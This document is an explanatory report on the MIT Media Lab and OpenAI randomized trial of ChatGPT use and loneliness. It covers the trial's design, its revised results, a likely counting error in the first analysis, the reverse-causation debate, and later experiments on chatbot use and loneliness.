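# The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomized trial of chatbot use and loneliness

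## How the trial was run and what it measured

In March 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported a four-week randomized trial of how talking with a chatbot affects people's loneliness and social lives. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 981 people who had used different forms of ChatGPT for different kinds of conversation. The result that drew most attention came from comparing participants by time spent with the chatbot rather than by group. Those who spent more time with it ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less social than those who spent less.

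Interpretations of that result differ. Fortune (2025) wrote that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Cathy Mengying Fang, the paper's first author, warned against concluding that more use necessarily does harm. The researchers assigned each participant a chatbot, but participants chose how long to talk to it, and lonelier people may have talked more. In October, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) revised their March paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, and no longer claimed that the assigned voice or topic altered the outcomes.

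Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI. The same four led a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), which used automated classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of more than 4,000 users to examine emotional use outside an experiment. The paper also summarizes the trial and gives many of its technical details. According to the paper, the OpenAI and MIT authors worked closely together on designing the trial, running it and analyzing the results, so the company whose product was being studied took part in every stage. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the findings, though its involvement is not evidence of bias. The researchers publicly registered their main questions in advance, which limits the bias that comes from choosing a question after seeing the data but still leaves room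 for judgment in the statistics and the wording of conclusions.

### What random assignment can establish

In a randomized trial, researchers assign people to treatments at random. With enough people, the groups are similar on average, both in traits the researchers measured, such as age, and in traits nobody measured, such as a recent breakup. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the treatment is the likely cause.

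This reasoning applies only to what the trial assigned at random, which was the form of the chatbot and the kind of conversation. Participants chose their own daily duration, the estimated average minutes per day they spent with the chatbot. Comparing heavy and light users within the trial therefore gives much the same kind of evidence as a survey that follows people for a month. For example, if a participant's closest friend moved away in the second week, that loss might cause the participant both to talk to ChatGPT more and to grow lonelier.

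The two preregistered questions matched the assigned factors. The first was whether loneliness, socialization, emotional dependence and problematic use would differ between people given an engaging voice and those given text or a neutral voice. The second was whether the same four outcomes would differ between personal conversations and non-personal or open-ended ones. Neither question included a predicted direction or concerned time spent with the chatbot. Phang and colleagues describe their own further analysis of usage patterns and participant traits as exploratory, and write that it cannot identify causal relationships.

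### The nine conditions

Participants used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles both text and speech, through the ChatGPT app on accounts created for the study. The researchers asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and let them use it as they liked beyond that. Each participant had one of three modalities (forms of the chatbot) and one of three tasks (kinds of conversation), making nine conditions.

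People in the text modality typed, and the researchers switched off the voice feature on their accounts. The two voice modalities used Advanced Voice Mode, in which a single model takes in and produces speech without converting it to text. Both kept OpenAI's standard instructions for that mode, with a short personality description added at the end. The engaging voice was instructed to be spirited and captivating, express feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions, to build a sense of empathy and connection. The neutral voice was instructed to be formal and efficient, and to keep an even tone whatever the user's emotional state.

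Only the voice chatbots had the engaging and neutral personalities, so the two voice groups differ mainly in manner, while the engaging-voice and text groups differ in both medium and manner. Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on the trial's conversations and found that the engaging voice produced more emotional cues than the neutral one, as intended, but that the text chatbot produced more than either. A difference between text and voice in this trial is therefore hard to attribute to sound alone.

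Each participant had one of three tasks. People with the personal task received a daily prompt on an intimate subject, such as asking for help reflecting on their most treasured memory. People with the non-personal task received a practical one, such as learning how to save money and budget. The open-ended group received no topic, which is closest to how people ordinarily use ChatGPT.

Some features varied within the conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each voice user a male-sounding or female-sounding voice, which the user could not change. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations was on, as were custom instructions, which let users tell the chatbot how to respond. Two people in the same condition could therefore have rather different chatbots. Phang and colleagues suggest controlling this more tightly in a future trial by either requiring personalization or forbidding it.

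Participants earned $100 for completing the study. Most aimed for roughly the required minimum of use, though a small group went far beyond it. The typical participant therefore had short conversations, partly because they were paid to. Phang and colleagues expect that assigning topics and voices reduced emotional use, which is mostly voluntary. They add that 28 days may be too short for well-being to change measurably.

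### The four outcomes

Participants filled in questionnaires before the study, after each daily conversation, every week and at the end. The daily ones covered how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. The main results are based on four scores, each the average of a participant's item scores on an existing questionnaire.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | A higher score means | First measured |
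|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness score | ULS-8, a short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale | 1 to 4 | Lonelier | Start of the study |
| Socialization score | LSNS-6, a short form of the Lubben Social Network Scale | 0 to 5 | More relatives and friends to contact or rely on | Start of the study |
| Emotional dependence | ADS-9, the Affective Dependence Scale | 1 to 5 | More dependent | End of week 1 |
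| Problematic use | PCUS, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1 to 5 | More compulsive or harmful use | End of week 1 |

For the loneliness score, participants rated how often eight statements applied to them, including "I lack companionship" and "I feel left out". Some items, such as "I am an outgoing person", indicate less loneliness, so the researchers reversed those ratings before averaging all eight. Moving one step on one item changes a person's score by an eighth of a point, so a reported effect of a few hundredths is smaller than one step on one item.

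The socialization score is a rough measure of the size of a person's active social circle, not of the hours they spend in company. It has six items, three about relatives and three about friends, such as how many relatives the person sees or hears from at least once a month and how many friends they could call on for help. Answers range from none, scored 0, to nine or more, scored 5. Friends known only online count. Someone who used to meet four friends every week and now exchanges one message a month with each of them could give the same answers as before. A lower score also does not show that someone stayed at home more.

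The trial measured emotional dependence using a questionnaire about unhealthy attachment to a partner, with the chatbot put in the partner's place. Its themes include intense longing, loss of autonomy and self-deception, and a high score indicates that someone feels they need the chatbot and is distressed without it. Problematic use is closer to addiction. It includes being preoccupied with ChatGPT, feeling bad when unable to use it, losing control over how much one uses it, and using it to change one's mood. Participants reported all four outcomes themselves, and people may not notice or admit a growing dependence.

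The trial first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week 1, after participants had spent seven days with their assigned chatbot. If the engaging voice made people dependent within days, the baseline would include that rise, and later comparisons would miss it. An early effect that then faded could look like an improvement. The loneliness and socialization measures do not have this problem.

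### The sample and its limits

The researchers recruited participants in the United States through CloudResearch, an online service that finds people for studies. The 981 people in the analysis had a mean age of 39.9 and were split almost evenly between men and women. Of the 903 who answered a question about companion chatbots, which are built for friendship or romance, 646 (71.5%) had never used one. Nearly 70% of the sample had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. Participants were mostly new to emotional conversation with a chatbot, so we can infer little from the trial about teenagers or people already firmly attached to one. Phang and colleagues note that they did not directly study vulnerable users.

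The loss of participants is a more serious problem. The study enrolled 2,539 people, but the analysis includes only 981 (39%). Those who remained were willing to chat and fill in surveys for a month, and may have been steadier or fonder of the chatbot than those who left. People who found the conversations upsetting had good reason to quit, and anyone who did would be missing from the results.

Some of the loss came from the researchers' own rules, which depended partly on usage. According to Phang and colleagues, participants had to complete the pre-study, weekly and post-study surveys, miss no more than three daily surveys in a row, and hold at least ten conversations in the assigned modality. Fang and colleagues state the rules somewhat differently, but theirs also depend on how much people used the chatbot. Such rules remove the lightest users, which narrows the range of use that can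 be compared. They can also make the randomized groups less comparable. Someone who dislikes talking aloud to a machine would probably fall short of ten conversations in a voice group and be excluded, but would remain in the text group. The voice groups would then contain more people who enjoy voice chatbots, and voice might look better than it is. The final conditions were similar in size, with an average of 109 people and a minimum of 99. If they also started at similar sizes, no condition lost far more people than the others, though the kinds of people lost could still differ.

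People in the voice groups could also type, because the researchers had no way to block text on those accounts. Any typing they did mixed text use into the voice groups, which would tend to make any real difference between voice and text look smaller.

The minutes of use are estimates. The researchers could have added up the lengths of the recordings for speech, but typed conversations have no such record, so they applied one rule to both. If the next message came within a minute, they counted the gap between the two messages as time spent. If it took longer, they counted 15 seconds. A person who spent three minutes reading a long answer and writing a careful reply would therefore be credited with only 15 seconds. Phang and colleagues checked the estimates against real audio lengths and found that they broadly matched but tended to be too low. They expect the undercount to be worse for text,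 so a text user had probably spent longer with ChatGPT than a voice user with the same recorded duration. This error affects any comparison of text with voice that adjusts for time.

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, and Phang and colleagues list the lack of a group without one among the things they would change. The design can show whether one form of ChatGPT led to different outcomes than another, but not whether using ChatGPT left people better or worse off than not using it. On average, participants finished the four weeks slightly less lonely and with lower socialization scores, but the trial cannot show that the chatbot caused either change. Other possible causes are the season, the weekly questions about participants' feelings, and the tendency of people who sign up at a low point to drift back toward their usual state. These would also have affected a group that filled in the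 same surveys for the same $100 without ChatGPT, so comparing the two groups would have helped isolate the chatbot's effect.

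## Whether the assigned voice or topic made a difference

The March and October versions of the paper differ on whether the assigned form of chatbot or kind of conversation made a difference. In March, Fang and colleagues reported that people assigned a voice chatbot ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned a text chatbot, for the same amount of use. In October, they reported no significant effect of any condition. Both analyses cover the same 981 people. The published tables suggest that the March analysis counted each person five times, which would have made small differences look much more certain than they were.

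### The March results

Fang and colleagues estimated the differences using regression, which compares groups while holding other listed factors fixed. Each result is a coefficient, the gap in average score between a group and its reference group. They compared the two voice groups with the text group, and the two assigned-topic groups with the open-ended group.

With daily duration held fixed, participants using the engaging voice scored 0.034 points lower on loneliness and 0.114 points lower on emotional dependence than those using text. Participants using the neutral voice scored 0.040 points lower on loneliness than those using text. These differences are small. The engaging voice's loneliness difference is what would result if about one in four of its users answered one of the eight items one step lower than the text group and the rest answered the same. Its dependence difference is about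 what would result if all of its users answered one of the nine items one step lower.

According to the March abstract, the advantage of voice was smaller at high levels of use, especially for the neutral voice. This is a comparison between light and heavy users, although the abstract's description of voice as "initially" beneficial could suggest that the benefit wore off over the four weeks. There were few heavy users, and they may have differed from the others in ways that had nothing to do with voice.

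The March account also reported differences by topic. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but less dependence. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence.

Holding daily duration fixed also weakens the benefit of random assignment, because the assignment may have affected how long people used ChatGPT. Suppose a typical person talks to the engaging voice for ten minutes a day, while only unusually keen people type for that long. A comparison at ten minutes a day then compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users, and these groups may have differed in loneliness from the start. The undercounting of typing time could also make text look somewhat worse than voice, since people who spent longer with ChatGPT tended to have worse outcomes.

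### The October results

In the October version, the main model adjusts for each person's starting score, age and gender but not for how long they used the chatbot each day, so it compares the groups as the researchers assigned them. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of modality or task on loneliness or socialization. There were some trends in other outcomes, but none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they write in the abstract that "no significant effects were detected from experimental conditions".

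The correction is necessary because the trial involved sixteen comparisons. It compared two voice groups with text, and two assigned topics with open-ended conversation, on four outcomes each. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If no condition had any effect and the sixteen comparisons were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one significant result. The four outcomes overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but a single significant result among sixteen would still be weak evidence.

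The October abstract is now on the Media Lab's page for the paper, where Fang and colleagues give no reason for the change. Part of the earlier account was still online in July 2026, in a joint announcement with OpenAI where the MIT Media Lab stated that "both model and user behaviors can influence social and emotional outcomes". The revised trial results do not support the claim about model behavior, at least for the differences in voice and topic that the researchers assigned.

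### How the March analysis may have counted people five times

The most likely explanation for the change is in the March paper's tables. The table of voice and topic coefficients lists 981 observations, one for each participant, but 4,896 degrees of freedom. In this kind of regression, the degrees of freedom equal the number of rows of data minus the number of coefficients estimated. The model has nine coefficients, so it must have used 4,905 rows, which is exactly five times 981.

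Extra rows matter because they affect the standard error, which measures the statistical uncertainty of an estimate. An estimate less than about two standard errors from zero is usually called non-significant. With independent data, the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, since each new person adds information. If someone photocopied every questionnaire four times and entered the originals and the copies, the copies would add no information, and each group's average and every coefficient would stay the same. But the software would treat the copies as new people and report standard errors too small by a factor of the square root of five, or about 2.24.

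Multiplying the March standard errors by 2.24 undoes this. For the effect of personal topics on dependence, the standard error rises from 0.020 to 0.045, close to the 0.044 that Fang and colleagues reported in October. With the corrected error, a gap must be about 0.09 points to be significant, rather than 0.04.

By the same calculation, the neutral voice's result for loneliness is no longer statistically significant. The March coefficient of -0.040 had a standard error of 0.014, so it was almost three standard errors from zero. With the corrected error of about 0.031, it is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. The engaging voice's loneliness coefficient was smaller, at -0.034, so it would also be non-significant with an error of similar size.

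The link between the engaging voice and lower dependence holds up better. Its coefficient of -0.114 goes from nearly six standard errors below zero to about 2.6, which is still significant on its own. Chance would produce a gap that large in either direction about 1% of the time. The simplest correction for multiple comparisons divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. In their preregistered question about voice, the researchers compared the engaging voice with both text and the neutral voice on four outcomes. That makes eight comparisons, which lowers the threshold to about 0.6%. The dependence result misses that threshold, though it would have passed if the researchers had planned only four comparisons. The result is tentative but worth testing in another trial.

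Other numbers in the March paper fit the same explanation. Four more regression tables give 978 degrees of freedom, but their F statistics do not match that number. An F statistic compares the variation a model accounts for with the variation left over, and it depends on the degrees of freedom, so one can be used to work out the other. The printed values fit about 4,894 degrees of freedom, again close to five rows per person. A figure elsewhere in the paper already shows standard errors of about 0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 to 0.05 for dependence, roughly what the correction gives.

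Even if the rows were repeated surveys of the same people and not copies, the March results would still be unreliable, because a person's answers are very similar from one week to the next. In a comparison between groups of people, treating five related rows as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(1 + 4r), where r is the correlation between one person's rows. The factor is 2.05 for a correlation of 0.8 and 2.24 for exact copies. The change from 0.020 to 0.044 is a factor of 2.2, which suggests that the rows were copies or near-copies.

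Removing daily duration from the model is not a good explanation for the larger standard errors either. Dropping a factor can raise standard errors because the variation it accounted for becomes unexplained. But to more than double them this way, daily duration would have to account for about four-fifths of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained. The number of minutes people chose to spend using the chatbot is very unlikely to predict loneliness or dependence that well.

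All this is an inference from published numbers, and the researchers have not acknowledged an error in either abstract. Another table in the March paper also pointed to the problem. It reports a model that accounts for repeated measurements of the same person, which showed no significant effects of condition. The October conclusion therefore agrees with an analysis that Fang and colleagues had already published in March.

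### How the conversations differed

Although the effects on well-being were not significant, Fang and colleagues found clear differences between modalities in the more than 300,000 messages they analyzed. People disclosed more about themselves in text than in voice. The text chatbot also replied with empathy most often, in 47% of its messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral voice.

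The neutral voice's instructions explain its low figure, but the reason for the high figure for text is less clear. People may find it easier to type something private than to say it aloud, particularly if someone else is at home. More personal messages also give the chatbot more occasion to reply with sympathy, so the greater empathy in text may partly be a response to what users wrote.

Unless dropout biased the comparison, the assigned modality changed how people talked and how the chatbot replied. This doesn't show that those changes affected how people felt, and the results don't fit the simple explanation that empathetic replies make people dependent. Text and the engaging voice were only four percentage points apart in empathy, yet the strongest remaining hint of a difference in dependence is between those two. The percentages may also miss important differences in the replies. Two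 chatbots can be equally empathetic on average while one encourages a distressed person to call a friend and the other encourages them to keep talking to it.

### Why a null result does not show that design is harmless

When a result is non-significant, the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with an effect of some size, and the corrected standard errors indicate roughly how large. For the neutral voice's effect on loneliness compared with text, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about -0.10 to +0.02. This is evidence against the neutral voice having left these participants much lonelier than text did, but a modest reduction in loneliness or no difference remains possible.

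The trial could easily have missed small effects. If the neutral voice really lowered loneliness by 0.040 points, a trial with this precision would find a significant result only about one time in four, even before correction for multiple comparisons. An effect would have to be about 0.09 points for loneliness, or about 0.12 for dependence, to have an 80% chance of being detected. A smaller effect would hardly matter to most individuals, but in a product with hundreds of millions of users, it could still slightly worsen loneliness or dependence for many people who are already struggling.

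Opposite effects on different people can also nearly cancel out in an average. For example, an engaging voice might comfort some people and lead others to rely on it. With around 109 people in each condition, the trial provides little evidence about a small vulnerable minority.

One of the most plausible ways for a chatbot's design to do harm is by getting people to use it more. The October model would include this effect because it does not hold daily duration fixed. But participants were paid to meet a daily minimum and most stayed near it, so a more captivating voice had less opportunity to lengthen their use than it would in ordinary life.

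The comparison also cannot detect harm that all the conditions share. Every participant used GPT-4o, so if its tendency to agree with people or its constant availability made all three groups equally lonelier, the comparison would show no difference between them. The trial did not vary the features that companion apps use to keep people attached, such as a persistent character that says it loves the user or objects when they try to leave.

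## Whether heavier use makes people lonelier or lonelier people use chatbots more

Fang and colleagues kept the trial's most widely reported finding in their October revision, that heavier users of ChatGPT finished the month with worse scores on all four outcomes. They write in the abstract that participants who voluntarily used the chatbot more "showed consistently worse outcomes", regardless of their assigned condition.

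"Lonelier" here means lonelier than lighter users who began with the same score. A heavy user's loneliness could fall over the month and still fit the pattern if lighter users' loneliness fell further.

### How large the differences are

Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day. The standard deviation, a measure of how much use varied between people, was about 2.6 minutes, inferred from the March tables. Each coefficient below is the difference in final score associated with one standard deviation more use, among people with the same starting score and condition. The last column divides this difference by the spread of scores at the first measurement so that the four outcomes can be compared.

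| Outcome | Difference per 2.6 extra minutes a day | In standard deviations of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness score | +0.034 | 0.04 |
| Socialization score | -0.054 | 0.06 |
| Emotional dependence | +0.106 | 0.15 |
| Problematic use | +0.040 | 0.11 |

The differences in loneliness and socialization are very small. For someone who averaged 15 minutes a day, the March model predicts a loneliness score about 0.13 points higher than for an average user who started at the same level, which is one step on one of the eight items. The predicted difference in dependence is about 0.39 points, or three to four steps in total across nine items. Most participants used ChatGPT far less than 15 minutes a day, so these predictions assume that the pattern among lighter users continues in a straight line.

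All four associations remain statistically significant after the standard-error correction described in the previous section. The loneliness coefficient is still about two and a half standard errors from zero, and the dependence coefficient is about six. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the associations, especially the one with dependence, and the dispute is about what causes them.

### The case for treating it as a warning

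Heavier users had worse results on all four outcomes, across text and voice and across kinds of conversation, which gives some support to the concern that heavy use is harmful. The comparison also adjusts for starting scores, so it doesn't simply reflect lonelier people using ChatGPT more and remaining lonely.

The true association could also be stronger than the published one. The researchers estimated minutes of use from the timing of messages, and random errors in a predictor usually make its association with an outcome look weaker. For dependence and problematic use, they adjusted for scores first taken after a week of use, which could have removed part of any effect.

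Phang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT very heavily reported more signs of dependence, both in the trial and among ordinary users, who were not paid to meet a daily minimum.

Still, the four outcomes are not independent evidence, because the same people answered all the questionnaires, and someone in a gloomy mood on the last day might give worse answers on each. Dependence and problematic use also overlap with the amount of use. A person who finds ChatGPT hard to stop using will probably use it more, so dependence and use would be associated even if minutes of use had no effect on dependence.

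Loneliness and socialization are the outcomes most relevant to the claim that chatbots replace human company, but they have the weakest associations with use. The Japan Times (2025) reported that higher use may correspond with "less time spent socializing", but the socialization score counts relatives and friends and does not measure time.

### The argument that loneliness came first

In May 2025, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues argued in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* that the trial does not support claims of harm. Their main objection is that loneliness may lead to chatbot use, and not the other way round. The trial's researchers did not assign how long participants used ChatGPT each day, and Ophir and colleagues think it plausible, if not likely, that people who were lonelier or more vulnerable at the start used it more.

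They also argue that the effects are too small to matter much in practice, and that participants used the chatbot too little for it to have affected them much. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. They find it more plausible that distress led people to the chatbot than that such brief conversations made them lonely or dependent.

The point about brief use is stronger than the point about small effects, because a small difference in dependence matters more if only 2.6 minutes a day produced it. If the whole association were causal and linear, an extra hour a day would raise dependence by about 2.2 points, more than half the width of the scale. But the effect could level off well before that. Heavier users may also partly be people who were already keen on ChatGPT, in which case an extra hour would raise dependence much less in other people.

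Other studies have compared heavier and lighter users, with mixed results. In the experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell more among people who sent more messages to a companion chatbot, though the result was barely statistically significant. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of companion-chatbot users by members of the MIT team, found no significant direct association between session length and loneliness. Heavier users had smaller social networks, but the survey could not show whether they had withdrawn from people or had turned to chatbots because they had few people to talk to.

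Both could be true. PsyPost described a 12-month survey by Folk and Dunn in which people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. The survey has an advantage over the trial's main comparison because it measured use before the outcome, while the trial's daily duration and final scores cover the same four weeks. But a third factor, such as a slowly failing marriage, could still increase both isolation and chatbot use.

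### Why the "Jonny" example fails

Ophir and colleagues illustrate reverse causation with an imaginary participant, Jonny, whose loneliness score falls from 32, the highest possible, to 22. Jonny has improved a great deal but is still lonelier than most people. The researchers argue that because the March model predicts final scores, it would associate Jonny's chatbot use with his high final score and not with his improvement. They recommend modeling the change in each person's score instead.

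This would be a good objection if the model ignored starting scores, but it includes them. In simplified form, the model is:

final score = a + b × starting score + c × daily duration + error

Subtracting the starting score from both sides gives a model of the change:

change in score = a + (b − 1) × starting score + c × daily duration + error

The coefficient for daily duration, c, is the same in both, so modeling the change doesn't alter the usage result as long as the starting score stays in the model.

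Jonny's data would make ChatGPT look better. His totals divided by eight are 4 at the start and 2.75 at the end. The March coefficient for starting loneliness is 0.877, so if the average score barely changed, someone who starts at 4 should finish at 3.6 or higher. Jonny finishes almost a point below that. If he were also a heavy user, his data would push the coefficient for use toward a link between heavier use and less loneliness.

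Modeling only the change in loneliness, without adjusting for the starting score, would give a different estimate, though not necessarily a better one. That approach could work well if people's use depends on how lonely they generally are. But if people used ChatGPT more because they felt unusually lonely when they joined, many would have returned to their usual level anyway, and that drop would be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot.

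### How reverse causation could still produce the result

Adjusting for starting scores removes only the loneliness that the first questionnaire measured. Suppose two people have the same starting score, but one is generally lonely and filled in the questionnaire after a pleasant weekend. By the end of the month, the generally lonely person will probably score higher. If generally lonely people also use ChatGPT more, heavier use will predict greater loneliness even if it doesn't cause it.

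It is possible to estimate the size of this error. Let r be the correlation between daily duration and the measured starting score, and let λ be the share of the variation in starting scores that reflects real differences between people and not noise. If those real differences stay the same over the month and chatbot use has no effect, the model will still report an association of

r(1 − λ) / (1 − r²)

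in standard deviations. With r = 0.2 and λ = 0.86, this gives about 0.03, most of the 0.04 that Fang and colleagues found for loneliness. Both inputs are assumptions. With r = 0.1 the false association would be only about 0.01, while a correlation a little under 0.3 would produce all of it.

Noise in the first measurement could account for most of the loneliness result, but probably not most of the dependence result. For noise to produce the dependence association of 0.15 standard deviations with λ at 0.86, daily duration and starting dependence would need a correlation of about 0.64. Even if the questionnaire were much noisier, with λ at 0.7, the correlation would need to be about 0.41.

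Adjusting for starting scores does not establish that use caused dependence. An event during the month, such as losing a job, could have increased both. Or someone who found in the third week that ChatGPT was good at helping with an anxious parent might have come to rely on it, and therefore used it more.

Ophir and colleagues also suggest using the weekly measurements in the usage analysis. Fang and colleagues had already reported a weekly model for dependence in March, in which the coefficient for use is 0.03, compared with 0.106 in the main model. Much of the larger figure may reflect lasting differences between people, with some both using ChatGPT more and depending on it more throughout the trial.

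### Traits and feelings about the chatbot

When Fang and colleagues also controlled for participants' traits and their perceptions of the chatbot, the coefficient for use and loneliness fell from 0.034 to 0.01, while the associations between use and the other three outcomes remained. This fits the idea that heavier users differed from lighter users in ways that explain most of their extra loneliness.

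However, the researchers measured some of the perceptions after participants had used the chatbot, and adjusting for something that use has changed can hide a real effect. For example, long conversations might lead people to see ChatGPT as a friend and, as a result, neglect other friends. Comparing only people who see it as a friend to the same degree would remove that effect. The drop to 0.01 is therefore compatible with both explanations, and adjusting only for traits measured before the study would be more informative.

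People who trusted the chatbot more, or were drawn to it as a potential friend, had higher emotional dependence and problematic use. People who had used companion chatbots before the study also tended to be more dependent. In March, Fang and colleagues reported that people more prone to becoming attached to others were lonelier at the end of the study, but this finding is not in the October abstract.

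These findings could help identify people at risk, but they do not show what causes the risk. Trust might make someone dependent, or dependence on ChatGPT might make someone reluctant to doubt it. The trial cannot have caused participants' previous use of companion chatbots, but people who seek out an artificial companion probably differ from others in many ways, including how easily they grow attached to one. So making a chatbot seem less trustworthy or less friendly would not necessarily reduce dependence.

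### Why the average fall in loneliness is not evidence of benefit

Participants were slightly less lonely on average at the end of the month. Ophir and colleagues argue that this should be the study's main takeaway because it fits the long-standing clinical view that people benefit from expressing emotions and feeling heard. But they also warn that a lack of clear evidence of harm is not evidence of safety.

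The average fall in loneliness during the trial is weaker evidence about cause than the comparison between heavy and light users. Those users went through the same month and filled in the same surveys, so they can at least be compared with each other. The trial had no group without a chatbot to compare the average fall against.

Dropout could also have lowered the average loneliness score if people who grew lonelier were more likely to quit. Participants' average socialization score fell too. If the before-and-after comparison were enough to show that ChatGPT reduced loneliness, it would also be enough to show that ChatGPT reduced socialization.

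Ophir and colleagues also rely on the March statement that people were less lonely "especially after interacting with an engaging voice-based chatbot". The claim about voice did have a comparison group behind it, but the October analysis found no significant effect of voice.

### What the extra minutes of voice use can show

Fang and colleagues recorded more daily minutes of ChatGPT use among people randomly assigned a voice chatbot than among those assigned text. This suggests a way to avoid reverse causation, since the random assignment increased some people's use regardless of their personality or circumstances. If extra minutes cause loneliness, the voice groups should have ended slightly lonelier than the text group.

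The voice groups did not end up lonelier, but the test is too weak to rule out that heavier use causes loneliness. If a voice chatbot added two minutes of use a day and the whole March association between use and loneliness were causal, the voice groups would end up about 0.03 points lonelier. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.09 points or more. For dependence, the expected difference would be about 0.08 points, also below the roughly 0.12 points that the trial could reliably detect.

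Voice also changed things other than time spent, including what people disclosed and how the chatbot replied. If speaking to ChatGPT made people less lonely while the extra time made them lonelier, the two effects could cancel out. The researchers' method also undercounted typing time more than speaking time, so the real difference in time may have been smaller than measured.

OpenAI said the trial was designed to give causal insights into platform features and "types of usage". The amount of usage is a separate question, and Ophir and colleagues recommend that future experiments assign participants different amounts.

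## What later studies found about chatbot use and loneliness

Later experiments went further than the MIT trial by randomly assigning whether people used AI assistants at all, or whether they had personal conversations with a chatbot. People's loneliness could not determine which group they joined, so reverse causation is a much weaker objection to these studies. In the two largest, one in the United States and one in France, people who used AI more ended up lonelier than those who used it less. Two smaller experiments found no significant effect on loneliness.

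### Giving up AI for two weeks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for fourteen days or one day. First author Dora Zhao told Dolan (2026, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*) that many experiments had studied people starting to use AI, while the team wanted to know about sustained use. Participants already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, about three times the average in the MIT trial.

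A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The control group took a one-day break from AI to make it harder for people in both groups to guess what the researchers were testing. After that day, the control group could use AI as usual.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). On the MIT trial's loneliness score, that would be less than one step on one of the eight items. People on the longer break also had 0.18 standard deviations more in-person contact and felt more socially supported. Their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

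Most participants had been using ChatGPT for practical help rather than company. About 84% named productivity as their most frequent use, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their past conversations. Zhao and colleagues propose that this practical help used to come from other people. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe might call a relative, and the call might turn to other things. Taking a break increased socializing, with no significant change in working time. The researchers also considered whether AI saves people time that they then spend with friends, but if that were the main effect, the break should have reduced socializing.

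The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. When people on the longer break described how their social lives had changed, only 7.7% of responses explicitly mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have sought from AI. In 9.2% of responses, people mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, which might happen with a break from any app. About 42% reported little or no change. In an exploratory analysis, Zhao and colleagues found that more socializing in the first week was associated with less loneliness at the end. But they did not assign people to socialize more, and people who were starting to feel less lonely may have gone out more as a result.

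The break reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but no more among those who used AI for more minutes a day. This is some evidence against the view that each extra minute with a chatbot makes people lonelier, since the heaviest daily users should then have benefited most from stopping. It fits better with a gradual change in habits, in which people stop thinking to ask a friend or colleague. However, participants estimated their own daily use, and errors in those estimates could hide a link between daily use and the benefit of the break.

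### How firm the abstinence result is

The researchers designed the study to detect effects of 0.30 standard deviations or more, three times the effect they found. They had also planned to compare one final score per person, but their main analysis pools several surveys from each participant. Zhao and colleagues report that a check closer to the original plan gave estimates of similar size and direction. Comparing single scores is less precise, though. Their comparison two weeks after the break has a standard error of about 0.07, judging from its p-value, so an effect of 0.10 would not be significant.

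In that later survey, the difference in loneliness was larger (0.16 standard deviations, p = 0.02) and remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants were free to use AI again, and those who had taken the longer break said they were using it less than the control group, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in use. It's therefore less clear whether the lower loneliness lasted because people continued to use AI less or because of social habits they had formed during the break.

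Uneven dropout may also have biased the results. Of the people assigned to the longer break, 86% completed the final survey of the two-week period, compared with 74% of the control group. Pay probably explains much of this gap, since the longer break earned a bonus of $80 and the one-day break only $5.71. If the control participants who left were those whose social lives were getting busier, the ones who stayed would be lonelier than the full group, and the break would look more effective than it was.

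Participants also knew how long they had given up AI for, and those who think a break from technology is healthy may have reported feeling better because they expected to. But that expectation should also have improved reports of mood and well-being, and neither changed significantly. OpenAI helped pay participants through a research grant, though Zhao and colleagues state that it had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish.

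The study excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out many of the people most attached to it. Its results may not apply to the users most relevant to the MIT trial's findings on dependence.

### Asking people to have personal conversations

The French experiment added chatbot use instead of removing it. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. This group ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group, and ate more dinners alone.

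*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants. The researchers had planned for about 8,000 people to finish, according to their trial registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026). That would be enough to detect effects of 0.06 standard deviations, roughly half the smallest difference in loneliness that the MIT trial could reliably detect between text and voice. A study this sensitive can find real effects that are too small for most people to notice, so results that all point in the same direction don't show that the harm is large.

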